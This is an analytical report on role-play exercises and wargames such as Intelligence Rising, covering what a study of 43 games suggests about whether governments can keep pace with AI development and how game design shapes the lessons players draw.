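# Role-play exercises as a test of decision-makers' assumptions about AI competition and governance

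## Role-play among the tools for thinking about the future

In a role-play exercise, people play real or invented actors and decide as those actors would. Armies have trained officers this way since the 1820s. Since about 2017, researchers have also built exercises about artificial intelligence (AI), in which players represent governments and the companies that develop AI.

In one of these exercises, the game Intelligence Rising, the team playing the United States government often makes a good rule for the previous generation of AI. The team of two or three people typically spends its turn on disinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons, problems that AI products have already caused. The facilitator running the game then announces what the technology companies did in the same period. One is automating jobs on a large scale, and another is working directly towards the most powerful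 system in the game.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe this as a pattern across 43 games, so any single session may have gone differently. They say one reason it is so common is that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. A player who leaves thinking "we would be too slow" may therefore have learned something about governments, or only about the rules of the game.

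### Exercises, games and the people who run them

"Role-play exercise" is the broadest of the terms in use. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play lasting hours, in which players discuss an unfolding situation and decide how to respond. A wargame is a role-play of conflict or competition in which opposing players' decisions change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) makes this interaction central to its definition, in which events "affect, and are affected by" what the players decide. A wargame need not involve war, and companies play wargames about mergers. The terms overlap. The designers of Intelligence Rising call it a tabletop exercise, but it is also a wargame because its teams compete.

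Role-play exercises vary widely in length and cost. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe decision games that last an hour or two, in which players answer questions about a prompt and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. Full-scale wargames can run for more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

Adjudication is the job of deciding what results from the players' decisions. Suppose a government team announces that it is nationalising an AI company. In free adjudication, the adjudicator uses professional judgement to decide whether the attempt succeeds. In rigid adjudication, rules written in advance determine the outcome, often with a roll of the dice. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators agree on an outcome. In a small exercise, the facilitator usually adjudicates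 as well as explaining the rules and keeping the game moving. Larger games may have a separate group of adjudicators, called the white cell.

None of these methods is neutral. Free adjudication depends on one person's view of the world, and rigid adjudication depends on the view the designer held when writing the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence handbook warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player" and recommends a light touch.

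### What goes in and what comes out

Forecasting means stating probabilities or dates for defined events so that they can be scored later. Each question has a deadline and a clear test of the answer, such as "Will the government require a licence for training AI systems above a stated size by the end of 2028?" The Brier score, a common penalty for error, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who said 80 per cent gets a score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Many programmes combine forecasts from many people. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, collected probabilities from several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public for RAND, an American policy research organisation.

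Crowds are good at forecasting specific events in the near term but bad at the large questions that policymakers care about, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). The article describes how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology addressed this problem by breaking three broad scenarios for the United States and China into measurable quantities, such as the volume of trade between the two countries and the size of Defense Department grants for AI, and asking its thousand forecasters about those.

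Scenario planning means writing several plausible futures around the uncertainties a plan depends on, usually without probabilities, and noting how the plan fares in each. Herman Kahn pioneered the method at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous during the 1973 oil crisis. Because planners don't claim that any scenario is likely, they are free to think about uncomfortable futures, but later events can't show a scenario to have been wrong.

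Expert elicitation means collecting and combining specialists' judgements by a set procedure. The simplest procedure is a survey, and a more elaborate one is the Delphi method. According to *The Delphi Method*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at RAND in the early 1950s for questions such as how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple a country's industry. Each expert answers alone and anonymously, so that the most senior or most talkative person doesn't sway the others. A coordinator sends round a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts may then revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the result is a pooled judgement, typically a median and a spread.

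RAND has compared the Delphi method with a forecasting crowd on China's ability to make advanced lithography machines (which print circuits on chips) by 2026 and by 2030. The Delphi group did slightly better, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). It is hard to conclude much from a small difference on a single topic, especially since nobody can yet check the answer for 2030.

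A role-play combines a scenario, a set of roles with aims and resources, some rules, and people. It produces a record of who decided what, in what order, in response to whom and, if someone took notes, why. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, writes that a good game produces increased understanding. The RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels offers a rule of thumb in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016): if the answer you want is a number, a wargame is the wrong tool. The UK Ministry of Defence handbook likewise holds that a game can show that something is plausible, but not what is probable. However, it also cites evidence from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that role-play can predict decisions in conflicts better than a single expert can, so the question is less settled than the slogan "wargames are not predictive" suggests.

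Role-play has an opponent, which the other tools lack. The writer of a scenario decides what the rivals will do, and may give them the moves that the plan already covers. In a wargame, someone else chooses those moves and wants to win. In 1912, William McCarty Little of the US Navy attributed the method's power to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

People can combine these tools. Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues (2019) describe a game that the European Commission based on written scenarios. It takes policymakers through alternative futures in under three hours. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, combines scenario planning with crowd forecasting.

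### Testing an assumption

In this report, an assumption is a belief that a plan depends on. Testing it requires stating it, exposing it to a situation in which it could fail, and recording whether the belief or the plan changes.

Suppose a ministry plans to write rules for each new AI system after its release. The plan works only if, say, eighteen months usually pass between a release and the first serious harm. The officials write down that belief before the game, because without a record it is very hard to tell later whether they changed their minds or are speaking with hindsight. The game then has to include a situation in which eighteen months may or may not be enough. Afterwards, the officials write down whether they still hold the belief and whether they would keep the plan.

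The requirement that the belief could either fail or survive is easy to miss. Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, warns that a game built to validate an idea that leaders like will validate it, whatever the idea's merit. A game built to discredit an idea will likewise discredit it.

A business case in the UK Ministry of Defence handbook comes close to a proper test. FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, commissioned a wargame about merging with a division of General Dynamics, a deal its managers had discussed for over two years. In play the FMC team could not strike the deal, and came to think that a different partner would suit the company better. The head of FMC refused to accept this and had the team replay the game several times with different starting assumptions. The result stayed the same, and he gave way. He asked why nobody had told him that the merger was such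 a dumb idea, and an employee answered that it had been *his* idea. (The handbook's authors wanted to revive wargaming in the British forces, so they had every reason to choose cases that ended well.)

When people say that an exercise "challenged assumptions", they may mean any of four things:

1. The players noticed an assumption they had been making.
2. They changed it.
3. The new belief is closer to the truth than the old one.
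4. Somebody later made a different decision because of it.

Players can notice an assumption without changing their beliefs, so noticing and belief change need different evidence. Noticing can be seen in what players say during the game or just after it. Showing that a belief changed requires asking players the same question before and after the game.

Players cannot tell from play alone whether the new belief is any truer. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels points to a real chance that players of open-ended role-plays will learn false lessons that the play deeply reinforces. For example, if the person playing China enjoys being the villain and breaks every agreement, the others may go home convinced that China will always cheat, and the experience will feel like evidence. Bartels recommends following such games with activities in which an instructor can correct mistakes.

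Officials held several prominent pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty observes that these often anticipated the course of the pandemic and the policy problems it caused, but failed to guide the response. For an exercise to influence later decisions, someone with authority has to act on the result. Rubel makes this point about the US Navy's games before the Second World War, which helped to replace the plan for a quick dash across the Pacific with a slower advance from island to island.

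A British game of 1905 is a more encouraging case. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a German attack on France. The Admiralty had assumed it could ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time France had lost. According to the UK Ministry of Defence handbook, the army's planners reworked their mobilisation and Channel plans as a result. All four claims look fairly good here, the third because the new figure depended on how many ships were available, which one can check outside the game. The handbook also lists the Entente Cordiale among the consequences, but Britain and France had signed it in 1904.

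### The assumption that there will be time

Much planning for AI depends on the assumption that AI will advance slowly and visibly enough for governments and firms to respond as they go. This gradual-progress assumption has a technical part, about how fast AI advances, and an institutional part, about how fast governments react.

The assumption holds as long as a government can notice a new generation of AI, agree on a rule and enforce it before the next generation that needs new rules arrives. If this takes three years and generations arrive five years apart, each rule has two useful years. If generations arrive one year apart, the rule comes into force when AI is already three generations further on. Secrecy delays the government's response, because it can't start work on a system it doesn't know about.

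The assumption can therefore fail even if AI advances slowly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues support their pessimism about regulators with the examples of cars, where they count roughly a hundred years of regulation before death rates began to level out, and social media, which went unregulated for over a decade. Both examples show a long *R* but provide no evidence about *T* for AI.

Playing Intelligence Rising does not test assumptions about the pace of technology, because its designers set that pace when they wrote the game. It partly tests assumptions about institutions. Players choose what their governments attend to, and an observer can record those choices as real behaviour. But the first tabletop version limited each team to two policy actions per turn, a limit based on a guess about how much a government can do at once.

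An exercise's design determines which half it can test. Bartels, whose classification Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four types of policy game. *System exploration* games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop. One could bring regulators and AI researchers together to see who they expect to spot a dangerous capability first. *Alternative conditions* games vary the circumstances and compare the decisions players make. *Innovation* games look for options outside current practice, for example a licence whose terms tighten automatically as systems improve. *Evaluation* games judge what players do against a standard, such as whether a government team's rule took effect before the system it covered came out.

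Alternative conditions games seem best suited to testing the assumption that AI progress will be gradual. Organizers could run the same crisis with a year between generations of AI and then with two months, keeping the government's procedures fixed, to see whether the players' plan still works. They could then fix the pace and change the procedures. Two runs would not be enough, because different players make different choices from the same starting point and dice add more variation. The UK Ministry of Defence handbook advises running several games before drawing firm conclusions.

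All four of Bartels's types are research games, which are meant to inform the people running them, whereas teaching games are meant to give the players an experience. One game can do some of both, but the handbook quotes Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who recommended in 1966 that one be chosen as the main purpose. A teacher can legitimately build the lesson into the rules. The simplest classroom games that Bartels describes take ten or fifteen minutes and often involve a single decision, and students can discover only what the instructor has designed. A researcher who designed a game this way would learn only what she had already put into it. The designers of Intelligence Rising describe it as primarily a teaching game, although they also use it to explore plausible futures and draw lessons for policymakers from how its players behave.

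## How the game Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a three-person role-play about the future of AI, with almost no rules. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game and its history.

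Over the next two years Avin developed the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. The developers asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player gave only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and 10,000 Chinese settlers about to arrive on Mars. By then, someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can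 do most of what people can, and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

Patterns are hard to find across games like that one because the roles change each time and the outcome depends heavily on what the facilitator believes about AI. In September 2019, a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day design sprint and wrote the first structured version, a tabletop game. After a second sprint in February 2020, the designers moved online because of the pandemic, and by April they were testing a version played through Google Slides and the chat service Discord. Its core rules stayed much the same until 2024.

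In-person games resumed in 2022, the same year a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game's development. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflected newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study of 43 games, so the rules below are those of the earlier online version unless stated otherwise. CSER also lists an educational board game and two free-form versions, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

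### The case for choosing role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024, first published in 2019) compares nine ways of thinking about where AI might go. Novels and films are imaginative, but they have to entertain, which draws them towards utopia or catastrophe. Experts writing from a single discipline offer depth but tend to predict badly. Surveys of experts record what they believe but not why, and all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Trend lines are a poor guide if progress speeds up or jumps. Workshops that bring together officials, specialists and the public avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive and take up a lot of busy people's time.

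Role-play lets people with different knowledge work through a future together, and the organisers can build surveys and trend data into the scenario. Avin concedes that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail a session and that much depends on the facilitator. He argues that there is more than enough AI fiction and too few realistic role-plays grounded in data, but he doesn't claim that role-play is the best of the nine. The shortage is a decent reason to build and test some role-plays, but it isn't evidence that they work. Avin had been running one for two years when the survey came out.

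*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi method to ask other specialists which questions and techniques researchers should prioritise. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered the open questions in the first round, and 12 of those went on to rate the suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. Games were among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures, according to the later paper on the 43 games, which has the same lead author. But a technique that the raters thought researchers could carry out may still be inaccurate. According to the Delphi study's own summary, statistical methods seem more promising, with judgement as a useful supplement.

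Avin and colleagues make a more specific argument, based on five conditions that earlier writers set for using role-play. The outcome should depend on several parties' decisions, nobody should be able to list the options in advance, many complex organisations may have to work together, and the parties should be in conflict. AI easily meets these four. The fifth is that people expect large changes. They argue that people who expect only small changes can extrapolate from current or historical examples and don't need a game.

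This last condition is awkward for anyone who wants to use the game to test the assumption of gradual progress. An official who holds that assumption expects changes small enough from one year to the next for her ministry to keep up, so she might reasonably conclude from the fifth condition that role-play is the wrong tool. She might be wrong, since gradual changes can add up to a large one over thirty years. The case for the game will most convince people who already doubt that there will be time to adapt.

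### How a turn works

The game's four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. In the first structured version, each team had two characters. Each state had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory.

Every team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Teams use soft power to persuade people, shape the news and pass laws. Hard power is military, cyber power covers hacking and defence against it, and the budget buys most other things. Teams also have "talent", which stands for AI researchers.

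A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. The actions are open-ended, so a government can tax a company, break it up, nationalise it or bomb it. Intelligence Rising's introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public but allow the other to be secret.

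Each team also assigns all its talent to either basic research or turning existing research into products and capabilities. Research moves the team along a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The first structured version had many branches, and players often found the choice overwhelming. Some picked at random, some took the first option that looked good enough, and some fixed on a distant goal. Avin and colleagues blamed this partly on the rules, but suspected that real developers might face the same difficulty.

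The online version has a simpler tree with two lanes and four levels. One lane covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top level contains two kinds of radically transformative AI: AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals, and Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do the same work.

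Advances on the tree also change the scores. On the sample cards in the slides, the first general language model adds a point of talent, a text-completion product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

The facilitator then resolves everybody's moves at once. Contested actions are decided by rolling several six-sided dice, with a 5 or a 6 counting as a success. The facilitator reports secret results privately and tells the whole room the public ones as a story about those two years.

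Some AI applications come with "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. A shared stability score, which developed from a "world chaos" measure in the first structured version, tracks how well the world is coping. It starts at 7 out of 10, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A US presidential election takes place every second turn, or every four years.

A team wins if one of its powers rises three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if stability falls to zero or if a team builds AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures. A dice roll at the end determines whether the system is safe. A standard session takes about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years.

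### One invented turn

The turn below and its numbers are made up. It assumes that a team rolls one die for each point of talent or power it commits and needs only one success, a roll of 5 or 6. With *n* dice, the chance of at least one success is then 1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

In the third turn, which covers years five and six, Alphabet has six points of talent. It puts two into a product that everyone can see and secretly puts four into a technology on the third level of the tree. The US government, worried about research at that level, spends three points of soft power on a law requiring a licence for it. China suspects that Alphabet is hiding something and commits two points of cyber power to breaking into its network. Tencent works on its own product.

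| Team | Move | Dice | Chance of success | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Secret level-three research | 4 | 80% | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| United States | Public licensing law | 3 | 70% | 1, 4, 6 |
| China | Secret cyber operation against Alphabet | 2 | 56% | 3, 5 |

All three moves succeed, which would happen about 31 per cent of the time. The facilitator privately tells Alphabet that it has the technology and China what its hackers found, but announces only the new law to the whole room. The US team now believes it regulated level three before anyone reached it.

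The facilitator has to decide whether the law covers a project that finished during the same two years. If licences apply only to new projects, the government acted too late and doesn't know it. If they also apply to existing work, Alphabet can't legally use its technology, but the government can enforce the law only if it finds out that the technology exists. China could tell the government in order to hurt Alphabet. It could also keep quiet and pass the stolen research to Tencent, which would then have the technology beyond the reach of American law.

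The players' decisions and the dice rolls were the same in both versions, but someone recording whether the government responded in time would write "no" after one ruling and quite possibly "yes" after the other.

### Where the designers' views come in

Facilitators make rulings of this kind throughout a game. Three people ran the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, and all three had helped design Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three differed on matters such as what happens when a state nationalises a company and how to decide whether an advanced system is safe. The facilitators also compared notes regularly, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. In the debrief after the early games, Avin and colleagues asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved an action, partly to expose the facilitator's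 biases.

The turn structure assumes that governments respond to new technology with a delay. All teams commit to their actions before anyone sees a result, so a government can't respond to a new technology until the next turn, and each turn represents two years. Real governments are often slower than that, but in an emergency they can act within weeks. The basic turn structure doesn't allow for this, although a good facilitator may let governments respond sooner.

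The designers argue that four teams, though a simplification, can produce a fairly plausible story because very few companies, and the states that govern them, have most of the influence over AI. They add that including many more actors would probably be wise where resources allow. The earlier free-form games had roles for the United Nations, advocacy groups and academics, and Avin and colleagues count the later focus on powerful actors as a limitation.

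The game's treatment of talent has dated more noticeably. In 2019 the designers saw the best researchers gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and attracting others, so they made researchers the scarce input. By 2024 they described computing power as a dominant factor. This matters to a team playing a government, because a state can count and restrict chip shipments far more easily than it can stop researchers from changing jobs.

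A government can win by building AGI or CAIS safely, or by becoming much more powerful than everyone else. The slides list no win condition for persuading the world to build neither. Players who race may therefore simply be doing what the rules reward.

The suspicion is partly right, but it can't be the whole explanation. Avin and colleagues had observed a small number of games before the online version formalised the win conditions. In almost every one, players kept using whatever resources they could spare to pursue more advanced technology, even when it was unclear what the advance would be good for and when earlier advances had proved destabilising. However, a technology tree also encourages players to pursue advances. Separating the players' own inclinations from the effect of the rules would require changing the rules and playing again.

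### The pace of the tree

The most important assumption here is how quickly a team can advance. In the invented turn, Alphabet needed one success from four dice and had an 80 per cent chance. If the rules had required three successes instead of one, the chance would have been 11 per cent. With the same four dice every turn, the average time to get the technology would rise from two and a half years to eighteen, which is longer than a standard game. The players would have behaved the same way, but the US government would probably have had its licensing system running for years before anyone needed a licence.

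Rewards that feed back into research add to the effect. In the original version, one more point of talent from an earlier discovery would have raised Alphabet's chance from 80 to 87 per cent. The designers therefore built in a modest version of the idea that progress in AI speeds up further progress.

The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game fast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the pace was faster than the designers' own median estimates, the dates by which they thought each advance was as likely as not to have happened. Avin and colleagues call this a "sped-up timeline" and say that such rapid progress is "in no way certain". They give several reasons for the fast pace. Nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, so the important events have to happen while today's institutions are still recognisable. Role-play works best when effects are large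 and uncertain, and a faster story is more engaging. Decision-makers also need to prepare for transformative AI if it might arrive within decades.

The last of these is a good reason to take the fast timeline seriously as a possibility. Suppose a designer's median date for some advance was 2050, but she saw a one-in-five chance of it by 2035. A government whose plan works only after 2035 would want to know that, and it would never find out from a game set at her median. The other reasons are about what makes a good game, and they would apply even if AI were certain to advance slowly.

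The designers later came to think that the game's pace had been more accurate than their earlier median estimates. Their view carries some weight because it meant admitting that those estimates had been too slow. But they were judging their own game, and their judgement must rest on real-world AI development, because no number of sessions could have shown whether the pace was accurate. They could also compare only the earlier parts of the game's technology tree with reality, because in 2024 they still regarded radically transformative AI as well beyond the generative AI of the day.

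The game's dice and cards therefore express the designers' opinion about how fast AI will advance. That opinion may be right, but a player who arrives expecting gradual progress and leaves expecting faster progress has been persuaded by a story and the authority of the people who ran it, without seeing any new measurement. According to CSER, the designers wanted the game to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" and to give them a stronger sense of what the gradual development of AI might mean. The first function listed on CSER's page is making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". That function is hard to reconcile with stress-testing, which must allow a belief to survive as well as fail.

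The game can test whether a plan would work if AI advances this fast. Officials who mean to write rules after each release may find in play that every rule addresses the previous turn's technology, and so learn that their plan depends on slow progress. They would still have to look outside the game to find out whether progress will be slow. Avin and colleagues say they stress the fast timeline in every debrief, so the debrief is a good time for players to record what they think of the plan separately from how fast they expect AI to advance.

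## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Their study of those games, written with Alexander Saeri, came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025. In most games the teams raced one another towards radically transformative AI. Agreements to slow down were rare and tended not to last, and the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

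The authors had fairly few written records. After each game, the facilitator was meant to fill in a form, recounting what happened and ranking how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games, and they also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri, who was not a facilitator, gave each of the other three authors the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each then separately listed what policymakers ought to know, what kept recurring in play and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers on a virtual whiteboard. The answers about recurring behaviour yielded 25 trends in 12 clusters.

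These are impressions, and for most of the games they rest largely on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write "often", "usually" and "in quite a few games" instead of giving counts, and they publish no tally of the eleven themes even for the games that have forms. A facilitator probably remembers a session that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended uneventfully. The authors accept much of this, presenting the paper as reflections and saying that a separate study using surveys and interviews is under way. Listing answers separately before discussing them was a sensible precaution because it stops the most persuasive person from setting the agenda, but it doesn't make up for the missing records.

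### Who played

Most games had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had between 20 and 60. The authors sort the games by the kind of group that played:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
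| Other | 3 |

CSER describes the game as a workshop for "present and future decision-makers". The players in the study were mostly future decision-makers, with courses, student groups and academic groups accounting for 22 of the 43 games. The study has no category for government bodies.

Some officials do seem to have played. Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), which covers November 2022 to April 2024, lists government teams working on AI policy and on technology foresight among the charity's clients. It doesn't identify the governments or give the number of officials who took part. The officials may have played in games that the study excluded for using the newer policy tree, or they may be among the players counted under "other".

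There is little evidence of later sessions with officials. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher said he would like to put the game in front of a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, so he presumably hadn't yet reached them. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* lists the charity's income from government contracts and grants as "N/A" for the years to April 2024 and April 2025, which doesn't show whether any government paid for a game. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session on a different game the charity built, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in science. The session includes experts from Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body, but helping to present a game is different from playing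 a minister in one.

The players also came from a fairly narrow group. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care a lot about the risks of AI, and other groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the United States. The authors acknowledge that their players were younger, richer and better educated than most people, and they would like other teams to run similar games elsewhere in the world.

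At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and the authors think this made the players' moves more realistic. It probably did for the moves of AI companies. But knowing how a language model works is less helpful for judging how a finance ministry will react to one, and the assumption that governments can respond in time depends on officials like those in that ministry.

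### From the first turn to the last

Government teams usually focus first on the harms of the previous generation of AI and turn to catastrophic risks only later. This was especially common in games played before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In some games, a government acted firmly on AI safety early on and then moved to other goals. The US team is often busy with elections, and in the turn before one it may spend its actions on keeping its party in office. AI decided a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

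Unsolved problems lower the shared stability score, which in the paper's example falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, about eight years into the story. The paper attributes the fall mainly to harms that nobody dealt with and hostile moves between the United States and China. These figures illustrate typical play and are not an average over the 43 games. The rules also make a decline likely, because each government has only two policy actions per turn and wants to use some of them against its rival. A player who believes governments will keep up can usefully ask afterwards what a better-organised team could have done with those two actions. If it could not have done much, the decline came mostly from the rules.

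By the middle of the game, the four teams have usually become two blocs. The Chinese government and company players spend most of their time planning together at the same table, although the facilitator introduced them as separate teams. The US team has to win over its companies, which often want something in return, such as lighter regulation. Later, the American side may set up a public-private partnership, while China tends to nationalise its company.

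The facilitators helped to produce this last difference. They normally require an extra dice roll when a US team tries to nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If the attempt and the extra roll each have a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 49 per cent. Real American politics may well work like this, but the paper's conclusion that nationalisation is acceptable in China and not in the West partly repeats what the facilitators already believed.

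China's conduct in the games is even harder to interpret. The authors report that China is typically steadier than the United States and puts more effort into making AI safe. Yet most of the people playing China were Europeans and Americans. The authors say that many players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that it isn't clear whether confident portrayals are accurate. They add that players have become more knowledgeable and confident over the years, but players can also grow more confident in a mistaken view of Beijing. The way participants played China is decent evidence of what Western players expect of a Chinese company. Chinese players might behave differently, and none of the games with a listed location took place in China.

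Spying goes on throughout the games, and theft of AI secrets is among the most common events. Governments, and to a lesser extent companies, use cyber power to steal or sabotage research, and some bribe a rival's staff instead. Theft matters most when one bloc leads in AI research and the other in hacking, which the authors say happened surprisingly often late in the game. A successful theft in the last turn can wipe out a lead that took years to build, even when companies and governments have pooled their cyber power for defence. Cyber power is especially destabilising because it is easier to hide. Teams generally build up armies where others can see them, but they can often build up hacking capacity through secret actions, so rivals have to guess its strength.

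Theft and racing often lead to several teams building radically transformative AI in the same final turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent with one system, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. A team that does its own safety work well can therefore still lose because of another team's poor safety work.

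At this point the blocs often start to negotiate, but they have little time and usually fail to find terms that satisfy both sides. If they do sign something, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier when verification is weak, as it usually is in a deal drafted in the last half-hour. Usually at least one party with a lot of AI research capacity cheats. The authors found that players had the best chance of success when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and then agreed on a treaty with strict checks.

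In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet was close to radically transformative AI and launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal it. The bloc that is behind reasons that the leader's new system could threaten its own survival as a state, so even a very risky attack looks better than waiting. Some attacks were military, and a few games involved nuclear weapons. War never improved a game's ending. It destroyed data centres, cost lives and safety research, and gave everyone a reason to rush. Fights over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips in the game's world, delayed AI development but didn't stop it.

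*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a RAND game about when a state would use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival's AI programme. The 43-game study called for a game like this, from a different team and with different rules. If losing blocs also attack in Breakwater, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of Intelligence Rising.

### Why nobody waited

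In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety, and company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important it was. Near the end of almost all the games, facilitators offered the team with radically transformative AI an explicit choice to delay deploying it. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

The lack of records weakens this finding less than most of the others, because three people would probably remember a team that turned down victory to run more safety tests, even if they disagreed about what happened "often".

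The same paper also reports that pausing AI development frequently led to better outcomes. The two findings are compatible because the successful pauses came before anyone had reached radically transformative AI, and nobody delayed once a team had such a system and could deploy it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the decision to deploy matters. Suppose a company has a finished system with a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Another turn of safety research would raise this to 80 per cent, but there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival deploys first, and the rival's system is also 50 per cent likely to be safe. If the company deploys now, it wins half the time. If it waits, it wins 32 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.8), and the rival wins safely another 30 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.5).

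A player who cares only about winning will deploy, because 50 is more than 32, while one who would be just as happy with a rival's safe victory will wait, because 62 is more than 50. A player will wait if they value the rival's safe victory at more than 60 per cent of their own.

If the decision comes a few turns earlier, when rivals are further from the finish, the chance of being overtaken might be 10 per cent instead of 60. Waiting would then give the company a 72 per cent chance of winning, so even a selfish player should pause. An agreement that holds rivals back has the same effect. Without one, the risk of being overtaken during a pause is small early on but much larger by the time the danger is obvious.

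The calculation also helps explain how the facilitators' views changed. They came to believe that a good outcome often requires the United States and China to guarantee each other's autonomy in advance, whoever builds the system first. In the example, such a guarantee makes the rival's victory less terrible, which weakens the case for deploying an unsafe system and for attacking the leader. The facilitators also grew more worried about war and more willing to accept China winning a race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. They are researchers in Britain and America who are strongly committed to Western values, so this was not an obvious conclusion for them. Their change of view is a good example of people rethinking an assumption about a rival, but it took four years of running games rather than playing in one.

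The benefit of early pauses is less certain than the calculation suggests. The paper doesn't report how many teams paused, and it describes such caution as "perhaps less realistic". Teams that agreed to pause may already have been cooperating well, so their games might have ended well anyway. The facilitators also judge how safe a system is, and they believe that time for verification makes AI safer. Even when teams kept to an agreement, the game typically ended with a dice roll.

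Teams may also refuse to wait only because the session is about to end. A team that delays in the last turn may not get another, and players who know this have little to lose by gambling. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) avoids this problem with a simpler race. It pairs anonymous players as rival companies, which can develop their technology safely or unsafely over a series of rounds. The company with the most development steps at the end wins. There are at least five rounds and ten on average, but players don't know which will be the last, so they can't save a reckless move for it. The main result, given in the title, is that falling behind leads to unsafe development. This makes it less likely that teams refuse to wait only because the session is ending, though the experiment has no government that could step in and no world for an unsafe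 system to ruin.

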